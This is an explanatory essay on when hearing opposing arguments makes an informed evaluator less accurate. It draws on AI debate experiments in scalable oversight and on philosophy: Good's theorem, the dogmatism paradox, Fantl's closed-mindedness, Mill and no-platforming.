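# When hearing both sides makes an informed evaluator less accurate

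## What it means for arguments to make an informed evaluator worse

Courts, review boards and newsrooms often have someone hear opposing arguments before making a decision, and AI researchers have proposed the same procedure for checking the work of advanced AI systems. Sometimes a person or an AI model that has already interpreted the evidence correctly hears the arguments and then reaches the wrong answer, even though most people expect the procedure to correct mistakes.

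A reviewer might have to decide whether either of two computer programs does what a client ordered. She reads the specification and the code of both programs and correctly concludes that neither works. The two programmers then argue in front of her, each defending one program and answering the other's objections. They tell her nothing that was not already in the specification or the code, but both sound competent, so she comes to think that one of them must be right and approves a program that fails. In 2026 Elasky and Nakasako saw AI models in the reviewer's role do this repeatedly on coding tasks, when two stronger models argued for solutions that were both wrong. A perfect reasoner could not expect additional evidence to make her judgments less accurate, so the harm must come from how real evaluators handle arguments or from how advocates choose them.

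### Terms

The reviewer is an evaluator, the person or model that must reach a judgment. Researchers who study advice and debate usually call this role the "judge." An evaluator with partial knowledge has some, but not all, of the evidence or skill needed to settle the question. The reviewer above had all the evidence, but perhaps not the skill to trace every line of code.

In a debate, two sides argue for opposing answers before a judge, who decides. In a consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, and the judge can usually ask questions. According to the short history in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Irving and colleagues proposed debate for AI systems in 2018, and Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023 for comparison.

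Both procedures come from research on scalable oversight, which studies methods for supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check alone. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) explain the motive in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (LLMs are large language models): training on human feedback requires the feedback to stay accurate even when AI systems reach and pass expert level. Many experiments in this field have an information asymmetry, in which the debaters can see evidence that the judge cannot, such as an article they quote from. The judge in such a debate receives evidence as well as argument, while an evaluator who already has the article receives mostly argument.

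AI researchers also use the word "debate" for a procedure in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, with no judge. Some of the clearest counts of correct answers gained and lost come from experiments with this procedure.

### Counting gains and losses

Let *a* be the baseline accuracy, which is how often the evaluator is right before, or without, hearing the arguments. Let *r* be the correction rate, the share of initially wrong judgments that the arguments turn right. Let *l* be the loss rate, the share of initially right judgments that the arguments turn wrong. A share 1 − *a* of the judgments start wrong, and the arguments rescue a fraction *r* of them. A share *a* start right, and the arguments spoil a fraction *l* of them. So:

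change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*r* − *a*·*l*

Arguments raise accuracy only if

*r* / *l* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

The right-hand side grows quickly. It is 1.5 for a judge who starts at 60% and 9 for a judge who starts at 90%. Suppose *r* = 0.4 and *l* = 0.1, and each judge answers 100 questions:

| Baseline accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
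| 60% | 16 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 70% |
| 80% | 8 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 80% |
| 90% | 4 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 85% |

The judge who starts at 60% accuracy gains 10 points from hearing the arguments, and the judge who starts at 90% loses 5. For both judges, the arguments are four times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The better judge loses accuracy because she starts with nine right answers for every wrong one.

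*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the same identity for the simpler case where a language model answers a question and is then asked it again, without seeing any arguments. On a test of school mathematics, the small model Llama3-8B rose from 71.0% to 78.1%, while GPT-4 Turbo, a far stronger model at the time, fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell even though it lost only 3.2% of its right answers, compared with 8.3% for Llama3-8B. It corrected wrong answers at about 7.5 times the rate at which it lost right ones, but a model that starts at 93.6% needs a ratio of almost 15 to keep its accuracy from falling.

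The identity also gives a break-even baseline, *r* / (*r* + *l*), which is 80% in the table. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that if the two rates stay constant, repeated rounds move accuracy toward this value from any starting point. With the rates in the table, the judge who began at 60% would rise to 70%, then 75%, then 77.5%. The judge who began at 90% would fall to 85%, then 82.5%, and would keep falling in every later round.

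In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) had three copies of GLM-4.6 answer 200 multiple-choice questions, discuss them for three rounds and answer again by majority. The panel started with 152 right answers and 48 wrong ones. Discussion corrected 5 of the wrong answers and made 6 of the right ones wrong, so accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.5%. The correction rate was about 2.6 times the loss rate, but it had to be about 3.2 times the loss rate to keep accuracy from falling. The half-point drop is too small to mean much, but discussion changed 11 answers between right and wrong, which the overall score doesn't show.

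The same authors show that counting only losses can mislead. In a replay of their larger collection of nearly 7,000 debates, keeping the first answer every time would have saved 251 right answers but lost 804 corrections. Counting changes of mind can also mislead. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compares the verdicts of a debating panel with those of a single model on several datasets. Where the two differed, the panel was right 54% of the time on one dataset and 30% on another.

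The identity holds by definition for any before-and-after comparison, but we can't use it to predict a change in accuracy until someone has measured *r* and *l* for the evaluator and arguments in question. The table above kept both rates fixed to isolate the effect of the baseline, but in practice they vary. An expert's few remaining errors may be unusually hard to correct, and her right answers may rest on reasons she can defend.

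Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, measured this variation in people who judged claims about COVID-19 before and after an AI debate. The debates corrected 61.5% of the wrong judgments held with low confidence and 33.3% of those held with strong confidence. The loss rate had no such trend, at 11.8% for low confidence, 20.2% for moderate and 13.1% for strong. More access to the evidence does not guarantee a better result either. In *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, a judge who could ask a hidden source a limited number of yes-or-no questions did worse on average than a judge who could ask none.

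The two rates also tend to rise together. When Yang and colleagues prompted Llama3-8B to look for mistakes in its answers, its average correction rate over three tests rose from 29% to 49%, and its loss rate rose from 9% to 32%. On those averages, the break-even baseline, below which reconsidering raises accuracy, fell from about 76% to about 60%.

### Discriminability and the decision criterion

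Overall accuracy treats all errors alike. An overseer who must accept or reject a proposed answer can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, and arguments can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well an overseer can tell right answers from wrong ones and how readily they accept answers in general.

Write *H* for the share of right answers that the evaluator accepts and *F* for the share of wrong answers that she accepts. The two measures, whose calculation Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out, are:

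d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Discriminability, d′, is 0 for an evaluator who accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and it grows as she gets better at telling them apart. The decision criterion, c, is how much support she requires before accepting an answer, and it is positive if she is reluctant to accept and negative if she accepts readily.

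Suppose she checks 500 answers, 400 right and 100 wrong. The first row below shows how she performs alone, and the other two show possible results after she hears arguments.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the arguments | 320 | 20 | 1.68 | 0 | 80% |
| After: lower criterion only | 360 | 34 | 1.69 | −0.43 | 85% |
| After: lower criterion and lower discriminability | 360 | 60 | 1.03 | −0.77 | 80% |

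In the middle row, she tells right answers from wrong ones as well as before but needs less convincing to accept an answer. Her accuracy rises by five points because most of the answers are right, but she also accepts 34 wrong answers instead of 20. In the last row, her accuracy is back at 80% and the number of wrong answers she accepts has tripled.

How much this matters depends on how the verdict is used. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, argue that in AI training, accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a rejection only withholds a reward. They therefore scored their judges by F1, averaged over right and wrong answers, since plain accuracy can favour a judge that gives the same verdict by default. But F1 can give different scores to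 judges that are both guessing at random. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge* calculated that such a judge can score 0.5 if it accepts half of all answers and 0.18 if it accepts 90%. It is safer to report *H* and *F* themselves.

Both kinds of shift occur in people. In *Misinformation effects in an online sample*, all participants watched the same video. Those who later read misinformation about it told true statements from false with a d′ of 0.21, compared with 0.49 for the control group. The online game Bad News, which tries to teach players to recognise false news, seems to act mainly on the criterion. *Re-examining the bad news game* summarises a meta-analysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, who found in all but two cases that players became more sceptical of headlines without getting better at telling true from false. Researchers still dispute that interpretation, according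 to a footnote in *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions*.

### Four conditions to compare

The words "worse" and "better" need a comparison, and an experimenter can put the same evaluator in at least four positions:

- No arguments: the evaluator has the question and whatever evidence she holds, and answers alone.
- Bare answers: she also sees the answer or answers that someone proposes, without any reasons.
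- One-sided advocacy: an adviser argues for one answer, as in a consultancy.
- Debate: two sides argue against each other.

Without the second condition, arguments can get credit for accuracy that a weak judge gained just by seeing a strong model's answer. Elasky and Nakasako concluded that any gains their judges made over working alone came from seeing the proposed solutions, and that the speeches added nothing measurable to accuracy. In one coding setup, their judge accepted 30% of wrong solutions when it saw only the solutions, 39% when each came with its own advocate, and 90% after a debate. But in a different format, where a critic could agree or disagree with a single proposed answer, Elasky and colleagues found that debate lowered false acceptance by 7 to 10 points compared with one-sided advocacy in three of five pairs of models.

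Many papers report that debate beats consultancy. Kenton and colleagues found this across all their tasks, but they warn that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A judge who hears only a skilled case for a wrong answer will often accept it. Debate can therefore beat consultancy and still leave the judge less accurate than hearing no arguments would.

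*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this pattern. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, accuracy fell from 84.4% on its first answers to 76.6% after consultancy, and from 85.3% to 79.0% after debate. The drop under debate was not statistically significant (p = .068), so the figures illustrate the pattern but do not prove that debate harms accuracy.

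The no-arguments condition needs care because people and models change their answers when simply asked to think again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, took questions on which five copies of GPT-4o had disagreed and asked each copy to reconsider without seeing the others' answers. The copies changed 37% of their answers. Reconsideration alone raised accuracy on these questions from 36.9% to 42.2%, compared with 45.9% when the copies instead read one another's answers and reasoning. A before-and-after comparison would attribute a nine-point gain to the discussion, which added fewer than four points beyond reconsideration. Likewise, unless the experiment includes a second look without arguments, *r* and *l* both include changes that the arguments did not cause.

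### Wrong, less sure, or further apart

The loss rate, *l*, counts only judgments that change from right to wrong. Arguments can also change a judge's confidence without changing the verdict. If a judge goes from 90% to 60% sure of the right answer after a debate, *l* does not count the drop, but the Brier score does. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, averaged over questions, so lower is better. This judge's score on the question rises from 0.01 to 0.16.

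Losing confidence is not always a harm, though, because an evaluator who was too sure should become less so. The participants studied by Rahman and colleagues were overconfident after both debate and consultancy, but less so after debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 after consultancy.

Average accuracy can completely hide polarisation within a group. In another of their experiments, Carro and colleagues instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either true or false background beliefs about a topic before they judged a debate on it. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 52.3% to 50.8%. But the two groups were further apart after reading the same debates. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among judges with true beliefs and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those with false beliefs.

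A group can also reach agreement without becoming more reliable. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) describes panels of AI judges in which dissenters joined whatever majority they saw after discussion, and minority arguments almost never persuaded the panel. An overseer can use disagreement among independent judges to identify cases that need a closer look, but in those panels a single round of discussion removed that disagreement.

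## Whether a rational person can gain by not hearing evidence

The reviewer who approved a failing program would have done better not to hear the two programmers. Philosophers have asked whether anyone could have good reason to refuse to listen before knowing what the arguments will be. Some start from a theorem that a perfectly rational person never gains by turning down free evidence. Others hold that someone who already knows the truth may refuse to be moved by arguments against it, even arguments she cannot answer.

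### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) recounts his example of a bet on a horse named Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride him, and another given everything we know about the race. On the theory Ayer was attacking, each probability is correct relative to its evidence, so it is hard to explain why a bettor should use the second.

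In a 1967 note, the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal Bayesian can expect to do at least as well by making a free observation before choosing an act as by choosing straight away. An ideal Bayesian gives every possibility a probability and revises it by the rules of probability when she learns something. She always picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

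The proof is short. Let *P*(*H*, *E*) be her probability that hypothesis *H* is true and the observation has result *E*, and let *u*(*A*, *H*) be the payoff of act *A* if *H* is true. If she chooses now, she must settle on one act for every possible result, and the best she can expect is

max over *A* of [ Σ over *E* of Σ over *H* of *P*(*H*, *E*) · *u*(*A*, *H*) ]

If she observes first, she can pick a different act for each result:

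Σ over *E* of [ max over *A* of Σ over *H* of *P*(*H*, *E*) · *u*(*A*, *H*) ]

For each result she might observe, the act she would pick given that result does at least as well as the single act she would pick without looking. Summed over all the results, the expected value of looking first therefore can't be lower than that of acting without looking. The two are equal only when one act is best whatever she observes. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare her to a government that wants to maximise total income. It will do at least as well by choosing the best tax regime for each state separately as by choosing one for the whole country.

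Others proved versions of this result before Good. Torsell traces them to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage. Ayer had asked about using evidence one already has, and Good's theorem did not quite answer him because it was about gathering more. Good replied that a person's existing evidence is like a file, and that consulting the file is a free observation. Schurz (2024), in *The Principle of Total Evidence*, uses the same proof to justify the rule that people should base their beliefs on all their evidence.

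Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and an evaluator gives A a probability of 0.7. She then receives a signal that indicates one of the answers. The table compares an ideal Bayesian, who knows how reliable the signal is, with someone who adopts whichever answer it indicates.

| | Signal right 60% of the time | Signal right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A if the signal names A | 0.78 | 0.90 |
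| Probability of A if the signal names B | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Accuracy of the ideal Bayesian | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy of someone who follows the signal | 60% | 80% |

When the weaker signal points to B, the ideal Bayesian becomes less sure of A but still answers A, so her accuracy stays at 70%, while the follower's drops to 60%. The stronger signal is more reliable than the ideal Bayesian's first judgment, so she switches to B when it points to B, and both she and the follower reach 80%. Even the weaker signal makes the ideal Bayesian's probabilities slightly more accurate, improving her expected Brier score from 0.210 to 0.203. The stronger signal improves it to 0.143.

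The ideal Bayesian still loses some right answers. Over 100 such questions, the stronger signal corrects 24 of her 30 wrong answers but makes 14 of her 70 right answers wrong. Ahmed and Salow stress that Good showed only that observing is better in expectation, and that any particular piece of evidence might mislead. A single case like the reviewer's therefore does not disprove Good's result. But if an evaluator reliably loses accuracy over many cases, at least one assumption in Good's proof must be false of her.

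### When the assumptions fail

The follower in the table breaks the assumption of correct updating. She would do better not to hear the weaker signal, and if she knows how she will react, she can work this out beforehand from Good's formulas. Ahmed and Salow point out that Good's argument requires the ideal Bayesian to know in advance that she will respond properly to what she learns. They also cite the economist John Geanakoplos (1989), who showed that the theorem can fail for people who take signals at face value, forget things, think wishfully, cling to their beliefs or fail to imagine some possibilities.

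She must also know how the evidence came to her. If she believes that the 60% signal is right 80% of the time, she will follow it even if her arithmetic is perfect, and her accuracy will fall to 60%. If the signal comes from an advocate who would have named B whatever the truth, it carries no information, so she should stay at 0.7. Real audiences often don't discount selected evidence enough.

Good called evidence "free" only if getting it required no sacrifice of any kind, including time and other opportunities. Ahmed and Salow note that he wasn't advising people to have every accountant in town check their tax returns. The proof also assumes that observing doesn't change the facts on which the observer's success depends. This assumption can fail when an opponent adapts to her behavior. If a blackmailer knows that someone never opens anonymous letters, he has no reason to write her one,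 so her refusal protects her by changing what he does. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false" and goes through the proof's assumptions.

A less obvious assumption is that she can tell exactly what she has observed. Ahmed and Salow borrow an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, in which an unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions. A person who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these numbers are even, so she thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the number is even, when it is odd. Wherever the hand points, a glance makes her think the wrong answer is more likely. If she had to say "odd" or "even", she would be right half the time by guessing without looking, but always wrong after looking.

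If she knew exactly what her evidence was, she could work out the hand's position and avoid the problem, because only a hand at 53 gives her the evidence "52, 53 or 54". The example depends on her being unable to distinguish that evidence from what she would have seen if the hand were one position over. Many philosophers think that people can always tell what their evidence is, and Ahmed and Salow do not claim to refute them. The example also depends on how her confidence is spread over the three positions. If a glance left her 80% sure of the true position and 10% sure of each neighbour, looking would help her. Looking starts to make her worse off when each neighbour gets more than 25%.

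In a variant of the example, she sees the hand for slightly longer when it points to an odd number. This lets her tell exactly where it points, but she can't detect that she had extra time. She becomes certain that the number is odd when it is odd, and two-thirds confident that it is odd when it is even. Suppose a bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if the number is odd. She can foresee that she will buy it after looking, gain 40 cents half the time and lose 60 cents the other half, so she should prefer not to look.

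This is a biased inquiry, since she can predict which side the evidence will seem to support. Good's ideal Bayesian can never be in that position. In the table, the weaker signal favors A 54% of the time, which raises her confidence in A to 0.78, and favors B 46% of the time, which lowers it to 0.61. The weighted average is 0.7, her starting confidence. If she could predict that hearing an argument would raise her confidence on average, she should already have raised it.

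Good also relied on expected utility theory, which rules out some common attitudes to risk. Many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Many of the same people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The economist Maurice Allais described this pattern in 1953. It violates the theory because the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million added to both, which should not change the preference.

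Suppose a lottery settles these gambles by drawing a number from 1 to 100, and the two options in each pair differ only if the number is 11 or lower. Someone with Allais's preferences can find out for free whether it is. If it is, both pairs reduce to the same choice, between a certain $1 million and ten chances in eleven of $5 million. Whichever she then picks, she goes against her earlier preference in one of the pairs. If the number is higher than 11, the two options in each pair pay the same, so the information makes no difference. In one of the pairs, then, free information can only lead her away from the option she now prefers. Ahmed and Salow don't decide whether such preferences are rational, but several decision theorists think they are, and on that view a cautious person may sometimes refuse free evidence.

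A similar problem arises for people whose beliefs are too vague for a single number. Good himself raised it in 1974 and credited it to Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld. Suppose someone is about to learn the result of a fair coin toss. She also has no idea whether some unrelated claim is true, so she gives it an imprecise probability of anything from 0 to 1. A friend who knows both facts tells her only whether they "match", meaning that the coin landed heads and the claim is true, or the coin landed tails and the claim is false. If they match, heads is now as probable as the claim. If they don't, heads is as probable as the claim's being false. In either case, her probability for heads could now be anything from 0 to 1.

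Whatever the friend tells her, her probability for heads goes from exactly one-half to completely vague. If she judges bets by their worst case, she would pay 40 cents for a bet that returns a dollar on heads before the friend speaks, but nothing afterward. She can foresee this, so she has a reason to stop the friend from speaking. According to Ahmed and Salow, many decision theories for imprecise probabilities produce such counterexamples, while others may preserve a weaker version of the theorem.

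Ahmed and Salow replace Good's advice with a more modest principle. A rational person should make her act depend on the true answer to a question whenever she can do so for free, but she need not learn the answer herself. A machine that bet on "odd" when the clock's hand was at an odd number and on "even" otherwise would win every time, although a person who looked at the clock would lose every time. The principle is safe because doing the same thing whatever the answer is also counts as "depending on the answer". An evaluator who can't stop herself from acting on an argument once she hears it can no longer choose to do the same thing regardless.

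### The dogmatism paradox

Good's ideal Bayesian is unsure of the answer and wants to choose well. In a lecture to the Cambridge Moral Sciences Club, the philosopher Saul Kripke raised a different problem, about someone who already knows the answer. Gilbert Harman published the best-known version in his 1973 book *Thought*.

Suppose a driver knows that her car is in the car park, because she left it there this morning. If the car is there, any evidence that it has gone supports something false and is therefore misleading. She can work this out, so she knows that any such evidence would be misleading. It seems that she should disregard evidence she knows to be misleading, so she may disregard anything anyone tells her from now on about the car being gone. Each step looks reasonable, but the conclusion would let anyone who knows something ignore all later evidence against it. *Dogmatism and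 Dogmatism* contrasts this with David Hume's maxim that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence".

Harman replied that new evidence can destroy the knowledge that such evidence is misleading. The driver knows this morning that any report that the car is gone would mislead her. When a trustworthy colleague tells her that a truck has just towed it, she may no longer know that the car is there. In that case, she also no longer knows that the report is misleading.

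Suppose, using invented numbers, that she is 99% sure the car is there. If it had gone, the colleague would say so 90% of the time, and if it were still there, he would say it had gone only 2% of the time. If he says it has gone, the probability that it is there falls to 69%. The car has gone in nearly a third of such cases, so it would be foolish to dismiss him.

Harman's reply covers only what she should think after hearing the report, but Kripke was also concerned with what she may decide beforehand. While she still knows where the car is, she could resolve not to listen to anyone who says otherwise, and so never lose her knowledge. One answer comes from Good's theorem, which implies that she cannot expect to gain from such a resolution if she would respond to the report correctly and listening has no drawbacks of its own.

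In a 1988 article, Roy Sorensen traced the mistake to the conditional "if my colleague says the car has gone, his report is misleading." He accepted that the driver knows this conditional this morning, but called it junk knowledge because she can't use it once she learns that its first half is true. Suppose someone is sure that his neighbour doesn't own a yacht. He can then accept "either my neighbour doesn't own a yacht or I own one too", which logicians treat as equivalent to "if my neighbour owns a yacht, so do I." If he later sees the neighbour's yacht, he will give up the conditional rather than conclude that he owns one. Similarly, the driver starts out more than 99% sure that her colleague won't correctly report the car gone. Once he reports it gone, her confidence that he is wrong falls to 69%.

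Both replies work best when the new evidence is strong. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio (2014) questioned whether they cover evidence too weak to destroy the knowledge. Suppose a less reliable person tells the driver that the car has gone, and he is only five times as likely to say this if it has gone as if it is still there. Her confidence falls from 99% to about 95%, and many philosophers would say that she still knows the car is there. If so, she also knows that the report is misleading, and she should go back to 99% under the principle that we should disregard evidence we know to be misleading. If two more equally reliable people independently tell her the same thing, she can dismiss each report in turn and stay at 99%, whereas counting all three would lower her confidence to 44%.

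Lasonen-Aarnio calls this principle Entitlement and acknowledges that it sounds natural. Relying on evidence one knows to be misleading seems like trusting a person one knows to be a pathological liar. In her view, philosophers must either give up Entitlement or live with dogmatism. The three reports are a reason to give it up, at least as advice. A person who follows it can be right about each report and still disregard the combined evidence that would have shown her she was wrong.

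### Fantl's case for a closed mind

Jeremy Fantl keeps Entitlement and accepts dogmatism. In his 2018 book *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, he argued that people sometimes know controversial things and should be closed-minded toward arguments against them. He summarizes the argument in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2024).

Fantl calls someone open-minded toward an argument only if she is willing to lower her confidence in her own view when, after spending time on the argument, she finds every step compelling and can't find a flaw. Someone who listens politely but has decided not to budge is closed-minded in this sense. So is a scholar who spends her life studying Zeno's arguments that nothing moves, if she never considers believing them.

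Fantl first argues that a person can know a conclusion is false even though she can't find the flaw in an argument for it. Most people know that things move, but few can explain exactly where Zeno's arguments against motion go wrong. Fantl extends this to disputed matters such as vaccines, global warming and whether Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone. He then argues that people should act on what they know. If you know that a glass contains petrol, you shouldn't drink from it. If an argument is misleading, that is normally a decisive reason not to be moved by it, so if you know it is misleading, you shouldn't be open to being moved by it.

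In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl thinks that a layperson can sometimes dismiss a clever argument more easily than an expert can, because she should expect to be unable to fault it. Stoutenburg's review of the book illustrates this with a coin. Two heads in a row are unsurprising from a fair coin, so they are weak evidence that the coin is biased.

The idea makes sense in Bayesian terms. Suppose an expert and an amateur are each 90% sure of a claim, and each meets an argument against it that seems flawless. Both would find a sound argument flawless 90% of the time. The expert would find an unsound one flawless only 10% of the time, so her confidence should fall to 50%. The amateur would find an unsound one flawless 80% of the time, so her reaction is almost uninformative and her confidence should fall only to 89%. This is ordinary updating, and Good's ideal Bayesian would do the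 same after hearing the argument.

A reviewer of *The Limitations of the Open Mind* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that an amateur in climate science who can't fault a bad argument against her position would be equally unable to fault a bad argument for it, so it is unclear how she could have become 90% sure in the first place. Fantl answers that she might have a different kind of support. For example, she may know something from testimony and be an amateur only in the statistics that the opposing argument uses. The reviewer isn't satisfied, because the amateur has no reason to think that the evidence she can follow is typical of all the evidence. He thinks she should suspend judgment if she knows of a large body of evidence that she can't understand and doesn't know how experts read it.

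According to the Notre Dame review, the agreement of experts is what protects the layperson. She may find the logician Graham Priest's argument that some contradictions are true compelling and still reasonably believe the law of non-contradiction, because she has reason to think that most expert logicians have examined the argument and rejected it. Without that reason, her sense that the law is obvious would not be enough. The reviewer adds a hard case in which an expert and a novice know the same thing and then meet an argument that neither can fault. The expert loses her knowledge because her failure to find a flaw is surprising, while the novice keeps hers, even as she watches the expert yield to the argument.

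Fantl largely concedes this last case in the *Précis*. An amateur who learns that experts can't find the flaw gains new evidence and may lose her knowledge. But he maintains that the argument alone need not have this effect, since she can reason that it was always going to look worrying to her. That seems right, but it makes whether she keeps her knowledge depend on whether experts can find the flaw, which is close to what the reviewer wanted.

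The same reviewer raises a more serious worry about avoiding evidence. Fantl agrees that if many historians testified on television that George Washington was not the first US president, a viewer would lose her knowledge that he was. But on Fantl's principles, a viewer who hears that the programme is about to start should change the channel, because she still knows that Washington was the first president. The reviewer calls this "ostrich epistemology". Changing the channel is the same as Kripke's resolution, and Good's theorem counts against it for the same reason, since a viewer who could weigh the historians' testimony correctly would have nothing to gain by missing it.

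Another objection concerns people who wrongly believe that they know something. Fantl answers that any true conditional can be misused. If a gun is empty, it is safe to pull the trigger, and this remains true even though someone who wrongly thinks her gun is empty may kill somebody. He acknowledges that his book gives little advice on how to tell when one knows. But anyone can check a gun by opening it, whereas the usual way to check whether one knows something is to see how well it survives opposing evidence, and Fantl advises people who know not to let such evidence move them. Following his advice would seem the same to a person who is confidently wrong as to a person who is right.

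Stoutenburg thinks that Fantl's reasoning works if people know controversial things as easily as Fantl supposes. Readers who dislike the conclusion should therefore question that assumption, and he leaves them to choose between dogmatism and scepticism. There may be a position in between. A person can be 90% sure of something, act on it and decline to look into every counterargument, while still letting good evidence make them less sure.

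### Mill's test of open challenge

John Stuart Mill made the classic case for hearing the other side in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people who silence an opinion because they are sure it is false are assuming that they cannot be wrong. He thought people could still act on their beliefs, but he distinguished between treating an opinion as true because nobody has refuted it, despite every opportunity, and treating it as true to prevent anyone from trying. He thought we are entitled to rely on Newton's physics because anyone is free to attack it.

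Mill gave further reasons to hear opposing views even when the accepted opinion is right. The rejected view may contain part of the truth. People who never hear their own view challenged also forget the reasons for it and come to hold it as a prejudice. "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that," he wrote. He wanted people to hear opposing arguments from those who actually believe them.

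Fantl can accept some of this. He allows that a person may study an argument with a closed mind to understand it or the people who find it convincing. Declining to be persuaded also silences nobody, and Mill's main target was suppression by governments and public opinion. They disagree about what entitles a person to be confident in a belief. Mill thinks she is entitled to confidence because the belief has faced its critics, while Fantl thinks she can know it is true without having looked at the criticisms, or after looking at them and failing to answer them.

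Mill therefore suggests that a person can test her own opinion by asking whether it has survived open challenge. The test is weak if she is the only judge, because a belief's survival or defeat shows little when the judge can't tell good arguments from bad. It means more when many people with different skills have taken part, which is also why the Notre Dame reviewer relies on experts. On this reading, Mill's argument requires someone competent to hear the opposing arguments, but doesn't require every layperson who holds the belief to hear them.

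### Hostile surroundings and public platforms

In *Can Closed-mindedness be an Intellectual Virtue?*, Battaly defines closed-mindedness as being unwilling or unable to engage seriously with relevant intellectual options. She regards it as a vice in ordinary conditions but a virtue in an "epistemically hostile" environment, one that makes it harder to get at the truth. Someone who knows the facts but lives among mostly false sources might lose that knowledge by taking each source seriously.

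An ideal Bayesian in the same surroundings could still listen, since she would give each source only the weight it deserved. Battaly's view is more plausible for real people, who need time to weigh a stream of falsehoods and sometimes make mistakes. But a member of a closed sect may also believe that she has the facts and that outsiders are trying to mislead her. From her point of view, she has the same reason to stop listening, and acting on it would be disastrous. To use Battaly's advice safely, a person needs some evidence beyond disagreement that her surroundings are hostile.

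*No-Platforming and Higher-Order Evidence, or Anti-Anti-No-Platforming* (Levy 2019) examines the practice of refusing people with inflammatory views the chance to speak in certain forums. In a shorter piece, *Why No-Platforming Is Sometimes a Justifiable Position* (Levy 2019), Neil Levy argues that an invitation to speak is itself evidence in favour of the speaker's view. He is replying to opponents of no-platforming, who usually say that the cure for bad arguments is better arguments.

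Levy argues that an invitation to speak provides higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how much trust a person or an argument deserves. When a university invites someone to speak on a subject, the audience learns that the university thinks the speaker is worth hearing. A rival speaker can answer everything the first one says about the subject, but her answers don't remove the evidence of credibility that the invitation provided. Levy concludes that hosts with good reason to think a speaker is wrong have an epistemic reason not to invite the speaker. He accepts that suppressing speech has drawbacks, and he thinks this reason only sometimes outweighs them.

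Stoutenburg's review contains a possible counterexample. When Columbia University hosted the Iranian president Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, the university's president, Lee Bollinger, used his introduction to denounce him for denying the Holocaust and supporting terrorism. Stoutenburg argues that an invitation need not honour the speaker, and that a university may invite someone only so that students can practise criticism. If the audience knows why the host invited the speaker, it can discount the invitation, just as the ideal Bayesian discounts an advocate. Levy's argument is strongest when people know only that someone was invited to speak.

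His argument also depends on the host correctly judging that the speaker's view is wrong, since a host who is mistaken will withhold evidence for the truth. An institution has an advantage over an individual because it can first consult specialists who disagree with one another. *Not Up for Debate* (2026) tests the common assumption that the decision whether to no-platform a speaker should depend on whether the issue is settled, meaning that evidence and good arguments support only one side. It gives epistemic reasons against no-platforming on settled issues and for it on unsettled ones, although stronger considerations can override these reasons.

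### Knowing that one is easy to persuade

The blogger Scott Alexander came to a similar policy by observing himself. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), he describes reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky when he was young and finding him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he couldn't believe he had ever been fooled, and then the replies to the rebuttals, which seemed obviously correct too. This went on for several more rounds.

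Alexander escaped by reading other cranks. Each had seemingly overwhelming evidence for a theory of ancient history, but the theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. At least some of the arguments that had convinced him had to be wrong, so he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe. If someone now offers him a brilliant argument that the Early Bronze Age was completely different, he doesn't want to hear it. If the person insists, he will agree that the argument makes sense but refuse to change his mind.

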